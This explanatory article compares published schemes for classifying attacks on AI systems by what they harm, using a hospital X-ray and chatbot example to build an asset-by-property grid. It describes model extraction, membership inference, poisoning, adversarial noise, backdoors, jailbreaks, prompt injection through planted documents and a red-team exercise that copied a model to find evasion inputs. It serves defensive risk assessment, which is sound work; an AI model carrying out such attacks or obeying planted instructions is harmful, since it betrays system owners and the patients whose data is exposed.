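# Classifying attacks on AI systems by what they target: intellectual property, privacy, integrity and availability

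## The four categories and where they come from

An attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a deliberate attempt to harm the system, its owner or the people whose data went into it. Security researchers have published many classification schemes, or taxonomies, that sort these attacks by the attacker's method, the stage at which the attacker strikes, or what the attacker harms. One common scheme of the last kind has four categories: the owner's intellectual property, people's privacy, the integrity of the system's behaviour, and the system's availability.

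Suppose a company trains a model on hospital records to read chest X-rays and sells access to it over the internet. A rival can send it thousands of X-rays, record its answers and train a copy on them, which harms the company's intellectual property. An investigator who has somebody's old X-ray can check whether the model is unusually confident on that exact image. If it is, the image was probably in the training data, which harms the person's privacy by revealing that they were probably a patient at one of the hospitals that supplied it. A fraudster can add faint noise to a healthy scan so that the model reports disease, which compromises the model's integrity. A vandal can attack availability by sending inputs that keep the model computing for so long that doctors stop waiting for it.

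*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, cites a real case of the noise attack, an experiment in which added noise changed a model's reading of an X-ray from normal to abnormal. All four attackers in the example use the interface where customers send their scans, but they differ in the damage they do.

### The parts of an AI system

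The X-ray model learned from *training data*, old scans labeled with a doctor's diagnosis. Training set the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns a scan into an answer. The *architecture* is the design that specifies how those numbers combine. Once in use, the model takes *inputs*, such as a new scan, and produces *outputs*, such as a diagnosis with a confidence score.

Systems built on language models have more parts. The developer usually writes a *prompt*, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's input. Software may add *retrieved documents* from a database or the web to the model's input. The developer may also give the model *connected tools*, such as an email account or a program that books appointments.

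*SoK*, a 2016 survey of security and privacy in machine learning by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, describes a machine learning system as a pipeline. Sensors or databases supply the raw input, software processes it, the model produces an output, and some other system acts on that output. In a self-driving car, a camera captures an image, software turns it into pixel values, the model outputs the label "stop sign", and the car brakes. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages, or earlier, while the developer is collecting training data. The survey is older than prompts, retrieved documents and tools, but they fit into the pipeline fairly easily. Prompts and documents are further inputs, and tools are further ways of acting on an output.

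Any of these parts can be an *asset*, which means anything of value that an attack can harm. The definition is deliberately loose. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions of *asset*, one of which is anything that has value to a person or organisation. The longer ones list intangible things such as data, software, a service, intellectual property and reputation. A working X-ray service is therefore as much an asset as the file of weights.

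The same part of an AI system can be both an asset and a way in for an attacker. A retrieved document might be a confidential memo that an attacker wants to read, or a web page where the attacker has hidden instructions for the model. The *attack surface* is the set of places where an attacker can get in, and much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing it up with the asset.

NIST's entry for *attack* includes the definition that best suits a taxonomy of harm: an attempt to gain unauthorised access to services, resources or information, or to compromise a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality. Under this definition, a failed attempt still counts, but someone must be making the attempt. Fog on a camera lens can make a car misread a road sign just as a saboteur's sticker can, but fog is not an attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues drew this distinction explicitly, listing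 eleven intentional failures and, in a separate table, six unintentional ones, including common corruptions such as fog and noise.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The three properties in that definition are together called the *CIA triad*, and the grouping dates back at least to 1975. That year, Saltzer and Schroeder reported in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that security specialists found it useful to put violations into three groups: an unauthorised person reads information, an unauthorised person changes it, or an intruder stops a legitimate user from accessing it. Their examples of the third group range from crashing the system to firing a bullet into the computer.

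The modern definitions say nearly the same. NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), which US federal agencies use to rate how sensitive their systems are, defines each property and also what it means to lose it:

| Property | What its loss means in FIPS 199 |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | unauthorised disclosure of information |
| Integrity | unauthorised modification or destruction of information |
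| Availability | disruption of access to, or use of, information or a system |

Agencies have to rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, because an asset can need one and not another. The standard gives the example of public information, where a loss of confidentiality might matter little because anyone may read it, but a loss of integrity or availability might matter more.

The meaning of "unauthorised" in these older texts matters for AI. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that it means contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information, and they warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. This describes the rival copying the X-ray model, who has a paid account and sends ordinary-looking scans. Siva Kumar and colleagues judged that seven of their eleven attacks, including model stealing, do not violate the traditional technical notion of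 access, so anyone who looks only for break-ins would miss them.

Confidentiality has always covered two kinds of secret, those of organisations and those of individuals. Saltzer and Schroeder classed the unauthorised use of a proprietary program as a release of information, and they defined privacy as something that organisations have as well as individuals. FIPS 199 refers to protecting "personal privacy and proprietary information". That phrase comes from US law, and NIST's *confidentiality* entry shows that current NIST publications still use it. The distinction between the two kinds of secret is therefore older than the four-category scheme, although the AI literature took more than a decade to arrive at it.

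### From two categories to four

The AI literature began with only two of the categories. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, were thinking about programs that learn to catch intruders or spam. Their running example was a network intrusion detection system, which labels each event on a network as either normal or an intrusion. They classified attacks along three axes:

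- *Influence*: whether the attacker corrupts the training process ("causative") or leaves it alone and probes the finished system ("exploratory").
- *Specificity*: whether the attacker is after one particular case ("targeted") or any case that works ("indiscriminate"), with a continuous range between the two.
- *Security violation*: whether the attack breaks integrity or availability.

In this taxonomy, only the security violation axis concerns harm. An integrity attack gets an intrusion labelled as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, both missed intrusions and false alarms, that the system is useless and its administrator may well switch it off.

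These definitions depend on seeing the learning program as a guard. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which gives a longer version of the scheme, describes security as protecting assets from attackers. The classifier's goals are to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets and from interfering with normal operation. The assets are the network or the inbox behind the filter, and nobody in this picture wants to steal the filter itself. The 2006 paper mentioned in passing that an attack might make a learner report information about its internal state, but it offered no category for such attacks.

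Five years later, some of the same researchers added privacy to integrity and availability as a third kind of security violation, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011). They described a privacy violation as one in which the attacker obtains information from the learner that compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. They acknowledged that the 2006 scheme had not captured such attacks, and called them "qualitatively different" from the other two. The Berkeley group defined integrity and availability violations as patterns of wrong answers, but in the X-ray example, the investigator with the old scan learns what she wants from a model whose answers are all correct.

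Huang and colleagues also described an attack that shows how close integrity and availability attacks can be. The attacker sends a victim emails containing a large vocabulary of ordinary words. The victim's spam filter trains on them, learns to associate those words with spam, and starts to block legitimate mail, which makes this an availability attack. The researchers pointed out that the annoyed victim would probably then turn the filter off and see the spammer's advertisements, the same result an integrity attack would have achieved.

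The 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues added the model itself as an asset to protect. It applied the whole triad to machine learning, and under confidentiality it placed both the model's structure and parameters, which "may be highly valuable intellectual property", and the training data, such as patient records. Later, the survey described its scheme as the triad plus "a fourth property, privacy". It gave a financial market system as an example where the model has to stay confidential, and a medical application as one where the training data has to stay private.

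They also noticed that the four properties fall into pairs. Confidentiality and privacy are close in goal and method, since both concern what an attacker can find out about the model or its training data. Integrity and availability are also close, and both concern the model's outputs. In their self-driving car example, an attacker can violate either one by tampering with what the car sees. Making the car misread a sign and accelerate breaks integrity, while feeding it images that make it stop and block the highway denies service to everyone behind it. Papernot and colleagues added that availability is hard to define for a model in isolation and makes sense only for the system around it, since a service can be slow but a file of weights cannot.

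The 2016 survey is inconsistent about what counts as privacy. One passage lists four properties, but the next lists three risks and uses "privacy" to cover confidentiality as well. A table of attacks on finished models puts model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it, under privacy alongside attacks that expose training data, perhaps only to save column space. The survey therefore contains the elements of a four-way classification but does not separate them cleanly.

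*Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) came closer. It covers neural networks that run on devices such as smart cameras and voice assistants, where the attacker may have physical access to the hardware. It sorts attacks into four groups by the attacker's goal: denial of service, user privacy violation, model privacy violation and integrity violation. It also sorts them by the attacker's level of access, in five steps from ordinary use of the device to opening up the chip. The goal and the level of access vary independently. For instance, an attacker can record the model by tapping the wires between memory and processor as the chip loads it, or recover a user's private input by measuring the chip's power consumption.

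They gave three motives for stealing a model. The model was expensive to develop, so the thief can sell it or use it. Having the model also makes it much easier to find *adversarial examples*, inputs altered so that the model gets them wrong. Finally, the attacker may hope to learn something about the data on which the owner trained it. The first motive concerns only the owner's intellectual property, while the second makes the theft a step towards an integrity attack and the third makes it a step towards a privacy attack.

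Isakov and colleagues defined privacy somewhat differently from the four-category scheme. By "user privacy" they meant the privacy of what the device senses or stores, such as past voice commands, and they treated training data only as a reason for stealing the model. The four-category scheme counts the exposure of a patient's training record as a privacy harm whether or not anyone stole the model to get it.

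In the same year, Siva Kumar and colleagues returned to the plain triad. They wanted a shared vocabulary for engineers, security responders, lawyers and policymakers, and revised it after trying out a first version with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners. They tagged each intentional failure with the property or properties it compromises. Model stealing is tagged as a confidentiality failure, and so are *model inversion* (working back from a model to features of its training data) and *membership inference* (finding out whether a given record was in the training data, as the investigator did with the old X-ray). The confidentiality tag therefore covers both a company losing its model and a patient losing her privacy.

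Some failures have more than one tag. A backdoor that a malicious supplier plants in a model compromises confidentiality and integrity, and a flaw in the software underneath the model can compromise all three properties. But poisoning, which means corrupting the training data, has only the integrity tag, even though indiscriminate poisoning is described beside it as aiming at something like denial of service.

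The word "integrity" in that catalogue raises a further difficulty. Siva Kumar and colleagues, following the tradition of FIPS 199, defined it as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. Yet the noise on the X-ray makes the model's answer wrong without changing its weights or anything else in the system. They tagged it as an integrity failure anyway. That is surely the sensible choice for AI, but it requires the broader meaning that Papernot and colleagues had used, in which an integrity attack produces outputs or behaviour of the attacker's choosing. In the 2010 version of the Berkeley definition, integrity attacks aim at false negatives and availability attacks usually aim at false positives, so making the model read a healthy scan as diseased would probably count as an availability attack. The four-category scheme avoids the problem by referring to the integrity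 of the system's *behaviour*.

Set side by side, the five schemes divide the ground like this:

| Scheme | The owner's secrets | People's secrets | Behaviour | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | no category | no category | integrity | availability |
| Huang and colleagues, 2011 | no category | privacy | integrity | availability |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | confidentiality | privacy | integrity | availability |
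| Isakov and colleagues, 2019 | model privacy | user privacy | integrity | denial of service |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues, 2019 | confidentiality | confidentiality | integrity | availability |

The four categories, then, are the CIA triad with confidentiality cut in two according to whose secret gets out. If it is the owner's, the attack is on intellectual property, and if it is a person's, the attack is on privacy. (A fuller derivation sets out assets as rows and the three properties as columns, and reads the categories off the grid.)

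Separating intellectual property from privacy is useful because an attack can violate one without the other. If the X-ray company publishes its model's weights, nobody can steal the model any more, but an attacker who uses the weights to find out who was in the training data harms the patients just as much as before. Conversely, a rival who copies a model trained only on weather measurements harms its owner but exposes no one's private information. An organisation that files both kinds of attack under confidentiality can easily overlook the patients, who have no contract with the company and will probably never hear about the attack.

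## Choosing what to sort attacks by

There are at least five accurate ways to describe the rival who copies the X-ray model, and each answers a different question.

| Sort by | Question | The rival's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Asset or security property | What is the loss, and who bears it? | The company loses control of its intellectual property |
| Technique | How does the attacker do it? | Model extraction: send scans, record the answers, train a copy |
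| Attack surface | Where does the attacker get in, and so where should the defence go? | The interface where customers send scans |
| Life-cycle stage | When does it happen? | After the company puts the model into service |
| Attacker capability | Who could do it? | Anybody with an account and enough scans |

All five descriptions are true at once, so the designer of a taxonomy has to choose which one goes at the top. People look things up by top-level heading and easily miss whatever is recorded further down.

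### The case for sorting by asset

A risk assessment weighs how likely an attack is against how much damage it would do, and the damage depends mostly on the asset. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, keeps a large catalogue of AI threats and defences called the AI Exchange. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* helps an organisation find the threats that apply to it by going through the possible impacts one at a time. For example, if the training data is not sensitive, the organisation need not defend against model inversion. One contributor admits that this sounds obvious, but reports having seen many protections against threats that did not matter.

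Sorting attacks by target lets a company whose model was trained on weather measurements dismiss the whole privacy category with one question. In a list sorted by technique, model inversion, membership inference and *training data extraction* (getting a model to output passages it memorised in training) would be separate entries, and the company would have to dismiss each one.

Sorting attacks by asset also makes people identify who was harmed, which the name of a technique often leaves unclear. *Prompt injection*, for instance, means placing instructions in text that a language model reads so that the model follows them. The victim might be a user whose emails the model forwards to a stranger, or a company whose service stops working.

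Some classifications of AI accidents already require a victim. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a taxonomy of AI harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. To count as an AI harm in this taxonomy, a case must have four elements: a person or thing that was harmed, a harmful event, an AI system that was involved, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm.

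Krawczyk and colleagues also offer some evidence that people can name the victim in practice. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, has a field for the harmed or nearly harmed parties, and contributors fill it in for nearly every incident. They are much less consistent with optional labels, such as the life-cycle stage and the type of harm. Classifying the loss therefore seems to be harder than naming the victim, which is a weakness of the asset principle.

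The other argument for sorting by asset is that the categories last. The best evidence comes from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATLAS lists *techniques* under *tactics*, where a tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve at one step of the attack. The number of techniques more than tripled in five years, while the number of tactics hardly changed. ATLAS launched in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 16 tactics (MITRE, 2021), and its September 2025 release had 66 techniques and 15 tactics (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders, gives about 101 techniques and 16 tactics for the release of 27 May 2026.

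MITRE now publishes a new release every month (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so the May figures are probably already out of date. Some of the growth must also come from MITRE writing up attacks that already existed.

Lists of goals do change, although tactics are not the same as assets. ATLAS borrows most of its tactics from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April 2026 release of ATT&CK split one long-standing tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The list of harms in the AI literature grew from two categories to four between 2006 and 2019. A taxonomy of assets will also need revising, but every few years instead of every month.

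### The case for sorting by attack surface

People who install defences have good reason to sort attacks by attack surface instead of impact. OWASP organised threats this way in an earlier edition of the AI Exchange, and used model theft to explain why. A thief can copy a model by querying it, take it from where engineers develop it, or break into the live system and read it from a file. OWASP called these "three very different attacks, with similar impacts".

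The table applies OWASP's example to the X-ray company. The controls are among those in the AI Exchange.

| Route | What the thief does | Controls | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | Sends many scans and trains a copy on the answers | Limit the rate of queries, watch for suspicious series of inputs, give less detailed confidence scores | Its lead over competitors, who now have a working imitation |
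| Development environment | Takes the weights or training code, for example from a data scientist's version-control system | Secure the engineers' computers and storage, and restrict who can open them | The exact model, and perhaps the know-how for building the next one |
| Live system | Breaks into the network and reads the weights from a file | Control access to the running model, keep the weights in protected hardware, obfuscate them | The exact model |

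A control on one route does almost nothing to block the others. Protected hardware cannot stop a customer with a paid account from sending scans, and a query limit cannot stop someone who has a data scientist's password. A manager whose list has a single entry for "model theft" could install the query limit, mark the entry as done and leave the other two routes open. The controls also require different staff. OWASP describes filtering a model's inputs and outputs as typically a job for data and model engineers, whereas conventional security staff know how to lock down a server.

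This is a strong argument, but it depends on what the taxonomy is for. OWASP said it sorted threats by attack surface because it wanted to link them to controls, which vary with the surface. Even so, in the same edition it told readers to use the impact of each threat to decide whether it applied to them, and so whether they needed a control for it.

The surface also doesn't fully determine the choice of control. The rival, the investigator, the fraudster and the vandal all use the customer interface. A limit on queries slows the rival and the vandal, who need to send many, but it barely affects a fraudster who prepared an altered scan on a stolen copy of the model and has to send it only once.

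*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on large general-purpose models, matches defences to the attacks they address. It lists output perturbation, which slightly alters the model's answers, as a partial defence against both model extraction and membership inference. It lists watermarking, which hides a signature in a model so that its owner can recognise a copy, only against extraction. A watermark can support a company's claim to its property, but it doesn't protect a patient whose record was in the training data.

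The current AI Exchange has moved partway towards the asset principle. Its summary matrix of threats used to be organised by attack surface and life cycle. Now the first column gives the asset and the impact, the second gives the attack surface, and the third names the threat. Under "model confidentiality", for example, each of the three ways to steal a model has its own row. The detailed chapters are still organised by the attacker's way in, with one on inputs, one on development and one on conventional attacks on the running system. Readers can therefore use the matrix to decide which threats to worry about, then engineers can turn to the chapters to decide what to do about them.

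### How published schemes choose

The best-known government taxonomy uses five principles at once. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (document AI 100-2 E2025, which shares its title with the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues), classify each attack along these dimensions:

- the type of system: *predictive*, like the X-ray model, or *generative*, like a chatbot
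- the stage of the life cycle at which the attack happens
- the attacker's goal, expressed as the property the attacker wants to violate
- the attacker's capabilities and access
- the attacker's knowledge of the system, from full ("white-box") to minimal ("black-box")

In practice, the attacker's goal comes first. The diagram for predictive systems has three circles, centred on availability, integrity and privacy. Around each centre is a ring of the capabilities an attacker would need, with the names of the attacks attached to the ring. The six capabilities are control over the training data, the training labels, the model, its inputs during use and the source code, plus the ability to send queries.

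Query access appears in all three rings of the diagram, an overlap that a plain list would hide. Someone who can only send inputs can still extract a model, find out who was in its training data, look for inputs it gets wrong, or mount an *energy-latency attack*, which is what the vandal does to the X-ray service. The X-ray company therefore cannot rule out any of the three goals by keeping its servers locked.

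A table of every combination would have been unreadable. Predictive systems alone would need 108 cells to cover two stages, three goals, six capabilities and three levels of knowledge, and many of those cells would describe impossible attacks. For example, an attacker who controls only the training data cannot start an attack after training is over. The diagram shows only the goals and capabilities, and Vassilev and colleagues cover the other dimensions in the text.

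Some of the taxonomy's choices cause trouble for a reader who wants to know who bears the loss. Model extraction is filed under privacy, which groups copying a developer's model with exposing people's personal data. According to the taxonomy, traditional security would use the word "confidentiality", but researchers in this field tend to use "privacy" for both. For generative systems there is a fourth goal, *misuse*, which means getting a system to help with something its developer forbids. The index lists "supply chain attacks" beside the goals, although a supply chain is a route of attack rather than a goal, and it lists several attacks under more than one goal.

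The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the underlying computers to older taxonomies. Of OWASP's three routes of model theft, only querying falls within its scope. A company that used the NIST document as its whole checklist would overlook theft using the data scientist's password. NIST published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft's abstract lists the same dimensions.

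ATLAS arranges attacks by the order in which an attacker works. Its tactics run from reconnaissance to impact, with the techniques for each listed underneath. CyberDefenders count 14 tactics that come from ATT&CK, since breaking into a company that runs AI is much like breaking into any other. In the other two, which are specific to AI, the attacker gains some level of access to the model and prepares an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practise on.

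In a 2020 exercise, Microsoft's own security testers attacked an internal model that decided on requests for cloud computing resources. They queried it until they could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. An asset-based taxonomy would record a harm to integrity, and perhaps one to intellectual property. ATLAS lists the steps of the attack in order, so a defender can ask at which step someone would have noticed it.

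Sorting attacks by technique is useful while an attack is under way, because the defender may not yet know the target. A defender who sees ten thousand odd queries from one account can recognise the technique before knowing whether the sender wants the model, patients' data or a way to fool the system. In a related judgement, Krawczyk and colleagues find ATLAS more suitable for day-to-day operations than general frameworks such as Google's, because security teams can feed it directly into the threat information they already collect.

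The drawback appears in the column for *exfiltration*, or getting stolen material out, which covers theft of the model, its data and other files. A security team can work with that, since stealing a model and stealing data may look the same on the network. A lawyer deciding whether to notify patients would need another column showing what was stolen.

Wang and Luan sort attacks by the direction in which each one works between data (D) and model (M), a principle not in the opening table.

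| Direction | Examples |
|---|---|
| D→D | breaking the encryption on a dataset, removing a watermark from an image |
| D→M | poisoning, harmful fine-tuning (retraining a model on bad examples), jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safety rules) |
| M→D | model inversion, membership inference, training data extraction |
| M→M | model extraction |

Unlike a flat list of harms, the scheme shows how one attack can help with another. An attacker who extracts a model (M→M) gets a private copy on which to try model inversion (M→D), and poisoning (D→M) can make membership inference (M→D) easier.

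Wang and Luan call privacy, integrity and availability an "orthogonal lens", meaning a way of sorting attacks that is independent of their own sorting by direction, but their table combining the two suggests that the direction of most attacks already indicates the property. All the D→M attacks in it are integrity attacks, and all the M→D and M→M attacks are privacy attacks. None of the ten attacks in the table is marked as an availability attack. This is partly because of the examples they chose, but an attack that overloads a service without touching its data or copying its model does not fit naturally in any of the four directions.

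The directions put copying a model and exposing its training data in different rows, a distinction that their privacy column loses. But the direction does not always show who the victim is. If a model memorised a company's confidential contracts, an attacker who extracted them would be working from model to data, and the victim would be the company.

Wang and Luan also sort the same ten attacks by timing, but readers can learn little about an attack from its life-cycle stage alone. Jailbreaks, training data extraction, model extraction, model inversion and membership inference are all listed as possible both when the model answers queries and in the wider deployment, though their victims are quite different.

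Lawmakers have been less systematic. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also lists the attacks and weaknesses that technical measures should address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. This list mixes techniques (the first three items), attacks grouped by the property they target (confidentiality), and weaknesses that an attacker might exploit (model flaws).

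The list is probably good enough for a law. Legislators want to make sure nobody overlooks the well-known attacks, and overlap between items does little harm. But the list would work badly as a template for a taxonomy. A backdoor that leaks data would count as both model poisoning and a confidentiality attack. Model theft and the exposure of a patient's data would share one heading, and an attack that slows the service down would have none, although the general duty to protect performance may well cover it. Much of the practical detail will come from technical standards. OWASP's contributors have supplied 70 pages to one of them, prEN 18282, a draft European standard on cybersecurity for the Act.

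### Matching the principle to the purpose

A collection can sort the same material in two ways for two sets of readers. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source collection that Krawczyk and colleagues describe, has an *effect view* for auditors, divided into security, ethics and performance, and a *life-cycle view* for developers, with six stages from understanding the business problem to deployment. An entry carries both kinds of label. For example, one entry concerns a language model that gave biased ratings to a neutral sentence about where a film was shot, depending on which country the sentence named. It is labelled "ethics" in the effect view and "deployment" in the life-cycle view.

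Asset and attack surface are the most useful pair of criteria for sorting attacks, because together they help a company decide whether to worry about an attack and what to do about it. The X-ray company could cross the four categories of harm with OWASP's three ways in (querying, the development environment and the live system) to get a table of twelve cells. Some of the cells would probably surprise the people filling them in. For instance, the cell for privacy and the development environment covers theft of the hospital scans themselves, which requires no machine learning and might well be the most harmful attack in the table. The integrity cell for the same environment covers someone adding wrongly labelled scans to the training set.

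Each further axis multiplies the number of cells, and people stop filling in tables that are mostly empty. Capability, life-cycle stage and technique usually work better as notes on an entry than as extra axes. The order of the two main columns hardly matters in a spreadsheet, where a manager can sort by asset and an engineer by attack surface, but in a printed document someone has to choose which one to organize the chapters by.

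| Purpose | Sort first by | Published scheme to start from |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which losses matter most, or explain to a board or regulator who was hurt | Asset | The first column of OWASP's current matrix |
| Choose controls and assign them to teams | Attack surface | The detailed chapters of OWASP's AI Exchange |
| Plan a test attack, or recognise a real one in progress | Technique | ATLAS |
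| Check each step of building a model | Life-cycle stage | AVID's life-cycle view |
| Judge which attackers are a realistic worry | Attacker capability | The rings in the diagram by Vassilev and colleagues |
| Trace how one attack makes another easier | Direction between data and model | Wang and Luan |
| Keep one risk register for managers and engineers | Asset, then attack surface | The whole of OWASP's current matrix |

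## Listing the assets and defining each category

The four categories mix two kinds of thing. Intellectual property and privacy are interests that belong to a company or a person, while integrity and availability are properties that a system has or loses. A single attack can therefore fall into two categories, one for the interest it harms and one for the property the system loses.

If "privacy" covered every harm to the protection of personal data, almost every attack on a medical system would count as a privacy attack. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, pointed out in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) that losing any property in the CIA triad can cause such harm. A breach of confidentiality exposes the data. A breach of integrity can lead an automated system to classify people wrongly and deny them a service, and a breach of availability can cut them off from their own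 data.

*AI Security Map* (2025), a scheme for organising knowledge about AI security, separates the requirements that an AI system must meet from effects on people and society, such as privacy violations and copyright infringement. Help Net Security's *AI Security Map*, a news article about the scheme, gives an example linking the two, in which a poisoned model becomes less accurate, its users get misleading results, and some of them lose money.

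Four headings cannot hold all those connections, but a designer can work them out in a fuller table first and derive the headings from it. The fuller table is the *asset-by-property grid*, which has a row for each asset and a column for each property in the CIA triad. Getting from there to the four categories takes five steps:

1. List the assets.
2. Record who owns each asset and who suffers if something happens to it.
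3. Ask whether an attacker could disclose it, alter it or make it unusable.
4. Fill in the grid with the answers.
5. Collapse the grid into the four categories by a fixed rule.

Suppose a hospital has built an AI assistant for its staff. One part is a classifier that looks for disease in chest scans. The hospital trained it on the scans and diagnoses of past patients. The other part is a chatbot that answers clinical questions by retrieving passages from a library of guidelines, some from national medical bodies and some the hospital's own. The chatbot uses a language model that anyone can download, and the hospital runs it on its own servers.

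### Choosing the assets

Published asset lists vary widely in length, and ENISA's is early and very long. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists the parts of a production line for models. OWASP's *General controls*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, and *Threat Modeling for AI*, by the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), give shorter lists.

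| List | Assets | Typical entries | Cells in a three-column grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | 72 | training data, data scientists, processors, the business model | 216 |
| Bitton and colleagues | 15 | a data store, a labelling tool, the trained model | 45 |
| OWASP | 12 | training data, the model, its documentation, its intended behaviour | 36 |
| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | 8 | datasets, inputs, outputs, model parameters | 24 |

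People are unlikely to fill in 216 cells carefully. ENISA's list is long partly because it has separate entries for the model, the trained model, the tuned model and the model's parameters, although a thief might well get all four by copying a single file. Assets can share a row if one event would harm all of them and the same people would suffer as a result.

ENISA also includes assets, such as operating systems and the lists that control who may open a file, that matter mainly because they give access to other assets. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of an encrypted store of personal data, where the key is valuable only because it protects the data, which is valuable in itself. In a taxonomy of harm, keys and processors fit better under attack surface. Most of the entries from Bitton and colleagues, who list one trained model among fourteen stores, tools and processing steps,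 do too.

A list of assets can also be too short. If the hospital listed only files and documents, the grid would have no obvious row for the fraudster with the noisy X-ray. The hospital therefore needs a row for the working assistant as a whole, similar to OWASP's entry for "intended model behaviour". That row also covers the vandal, who leaves every file intact.

### Recording owners and victims

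Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, define an asset as any valuable logical or physical object that the organisation owns. Their notation records which people or programs can read or change each asset. In their example, a user called John has write access to a file of training data, so he can modify or delete it. These access records help an investigator list suspects, but if the file contains patient data, neither ownership nor access identifies the patients.

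ENISA's list of assets has the same gap. It includes eight kinds of people and organisations, among them cloud providers, data engineers and end users, but not the people the data describes. So the hospital should record the owner and the likely victims separately.

| Asset | Owner | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Training records (old scans with diagnoses) | Hospital | The patients in them, and later patients if the diagnoses are wrong |
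| Classifier weights | Hospital | The hospital, and patients whose scans the classifier reads |
| Language model weights | The developer that published them | Patients whose doctors rely on the chatbot |
| New scans and their readings | Hospital | The patients on the scans |
| Staff questions and the chatbot's answers | Hospital | The patients they mention, and the staff who asked |
| Guideline library and its search index | National bodies and the hospital | The hospital, and patients whose doctors follow the guidelines |
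| The chatbot's prompt | Hospital | The hospital, and patients if the chatbot misbehaves |
| The working assistant | Hospital | Staff and patients |

Patients appear in every row of the table, although they own none of the assets in it. A hospital that recorded only owners would leave patients out and list almost no one but itself.

### Asking what an attacker could do

The next step is to ask whether somebody could disclose each asset, alter it or make it unusable. People tend to say "no" too quickly, because they imagine an intruder opening a file. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore divide reading and writing into four abilities each and leave availability whole:

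| Question | What the attacker might be able to do |
|---|---|
| Could somebody disclose it? | Read all of it; read part of it; infer something about it from its effects; see whether and how often the system uses it |
| Could somebody alter it? | Change anything in it; change it within limits; influence it through something else; add to it without being able to read it |
| Could somebody make it unusable? | Withhold it, for example by deleting it or overloading the service |

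The hospital's training records are an example of why the weaker forms of reading matter. As Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out, an attacker can learn about the records by studying how the classifier behaves, even though the hospital does not keep them on the server that runs it.

In their view, the ability to add material to a system without being able to read what it holds is unusually common and damaging in AI. It is enough for prompt injection and for some kinds of poisoning. An outsider may be unable to open the hospital's guideline library but may be able to get a document into it if the hospital collects guidelines automatically from the web.

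The search index that the chatbot uses to find relevant passages is another weak point. It stores each passage as a list of numbers. OWASP warns that anyone who can write to the index can change what the chatbot retrieves without altering any documents. Someone who can read the index may be able to reconstruct the text from the numbers. The index also rarely enforces the source system's access permissions, so if a doctor files case notes among the guidelines, the chatbot may reveal them to colleagues who have no right to see them.

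### Filling in and collapsing the grid

The rule for turning the grid into four categories goes column by column:

- *Disclosed:* look at what the attacker learns. Information about an identifiable person counts under privacy, and an organisation's confidential material counts under intellectual property. If the attacker learns both, record both.
- *Altered:* count it under integrity, whoever owns the asset.
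- *Made unusable:* count it under availability, whoever owns the asset.

Applied to the hospital, the rule gives this:

| Asset | If somebody discloses it | If somebody alters it | If nobody can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Privacy: strangers learn patients' diagnoses | Integrity: the classifier learns from false diagnoses | Availability: the hospital cannot retrain the classifier |
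| Classifier weights | Intellectual property: a company copies the classifier. Privacy: the weights may reveal patients' data | Integrity: the classifier misses disease | Availability: the classifier will not start |
| Language model weights | No harm, as they are already public | Integrity: the chatbot gives bad advice | Availability: the chatbot is down until somebody downloads the model again |
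| New scans and readings | Privacy: strangers see a patient's results | Integrity: the classifier reads a swapped or doctored scan | Availability: doctors wait for results |
| Staff questions and answers | Privacy: strangers read about a patient's case | Integrity: a doctor sees the wrong dose | Availability: doctors cannot look up earlier answers |
| Guideline library and index | Intellectual property: the hospital's own guidelines get out | Integrity: the chatbot quotes a planted guideline | Availability: the chatbot cannot look anything up |
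| The chatbot's prompt | Intellectual property: outsiders read the hospital's instructions | Integrity: the chatbot works from somebody else's instructions | Availability: the chatbot loses its instructions |
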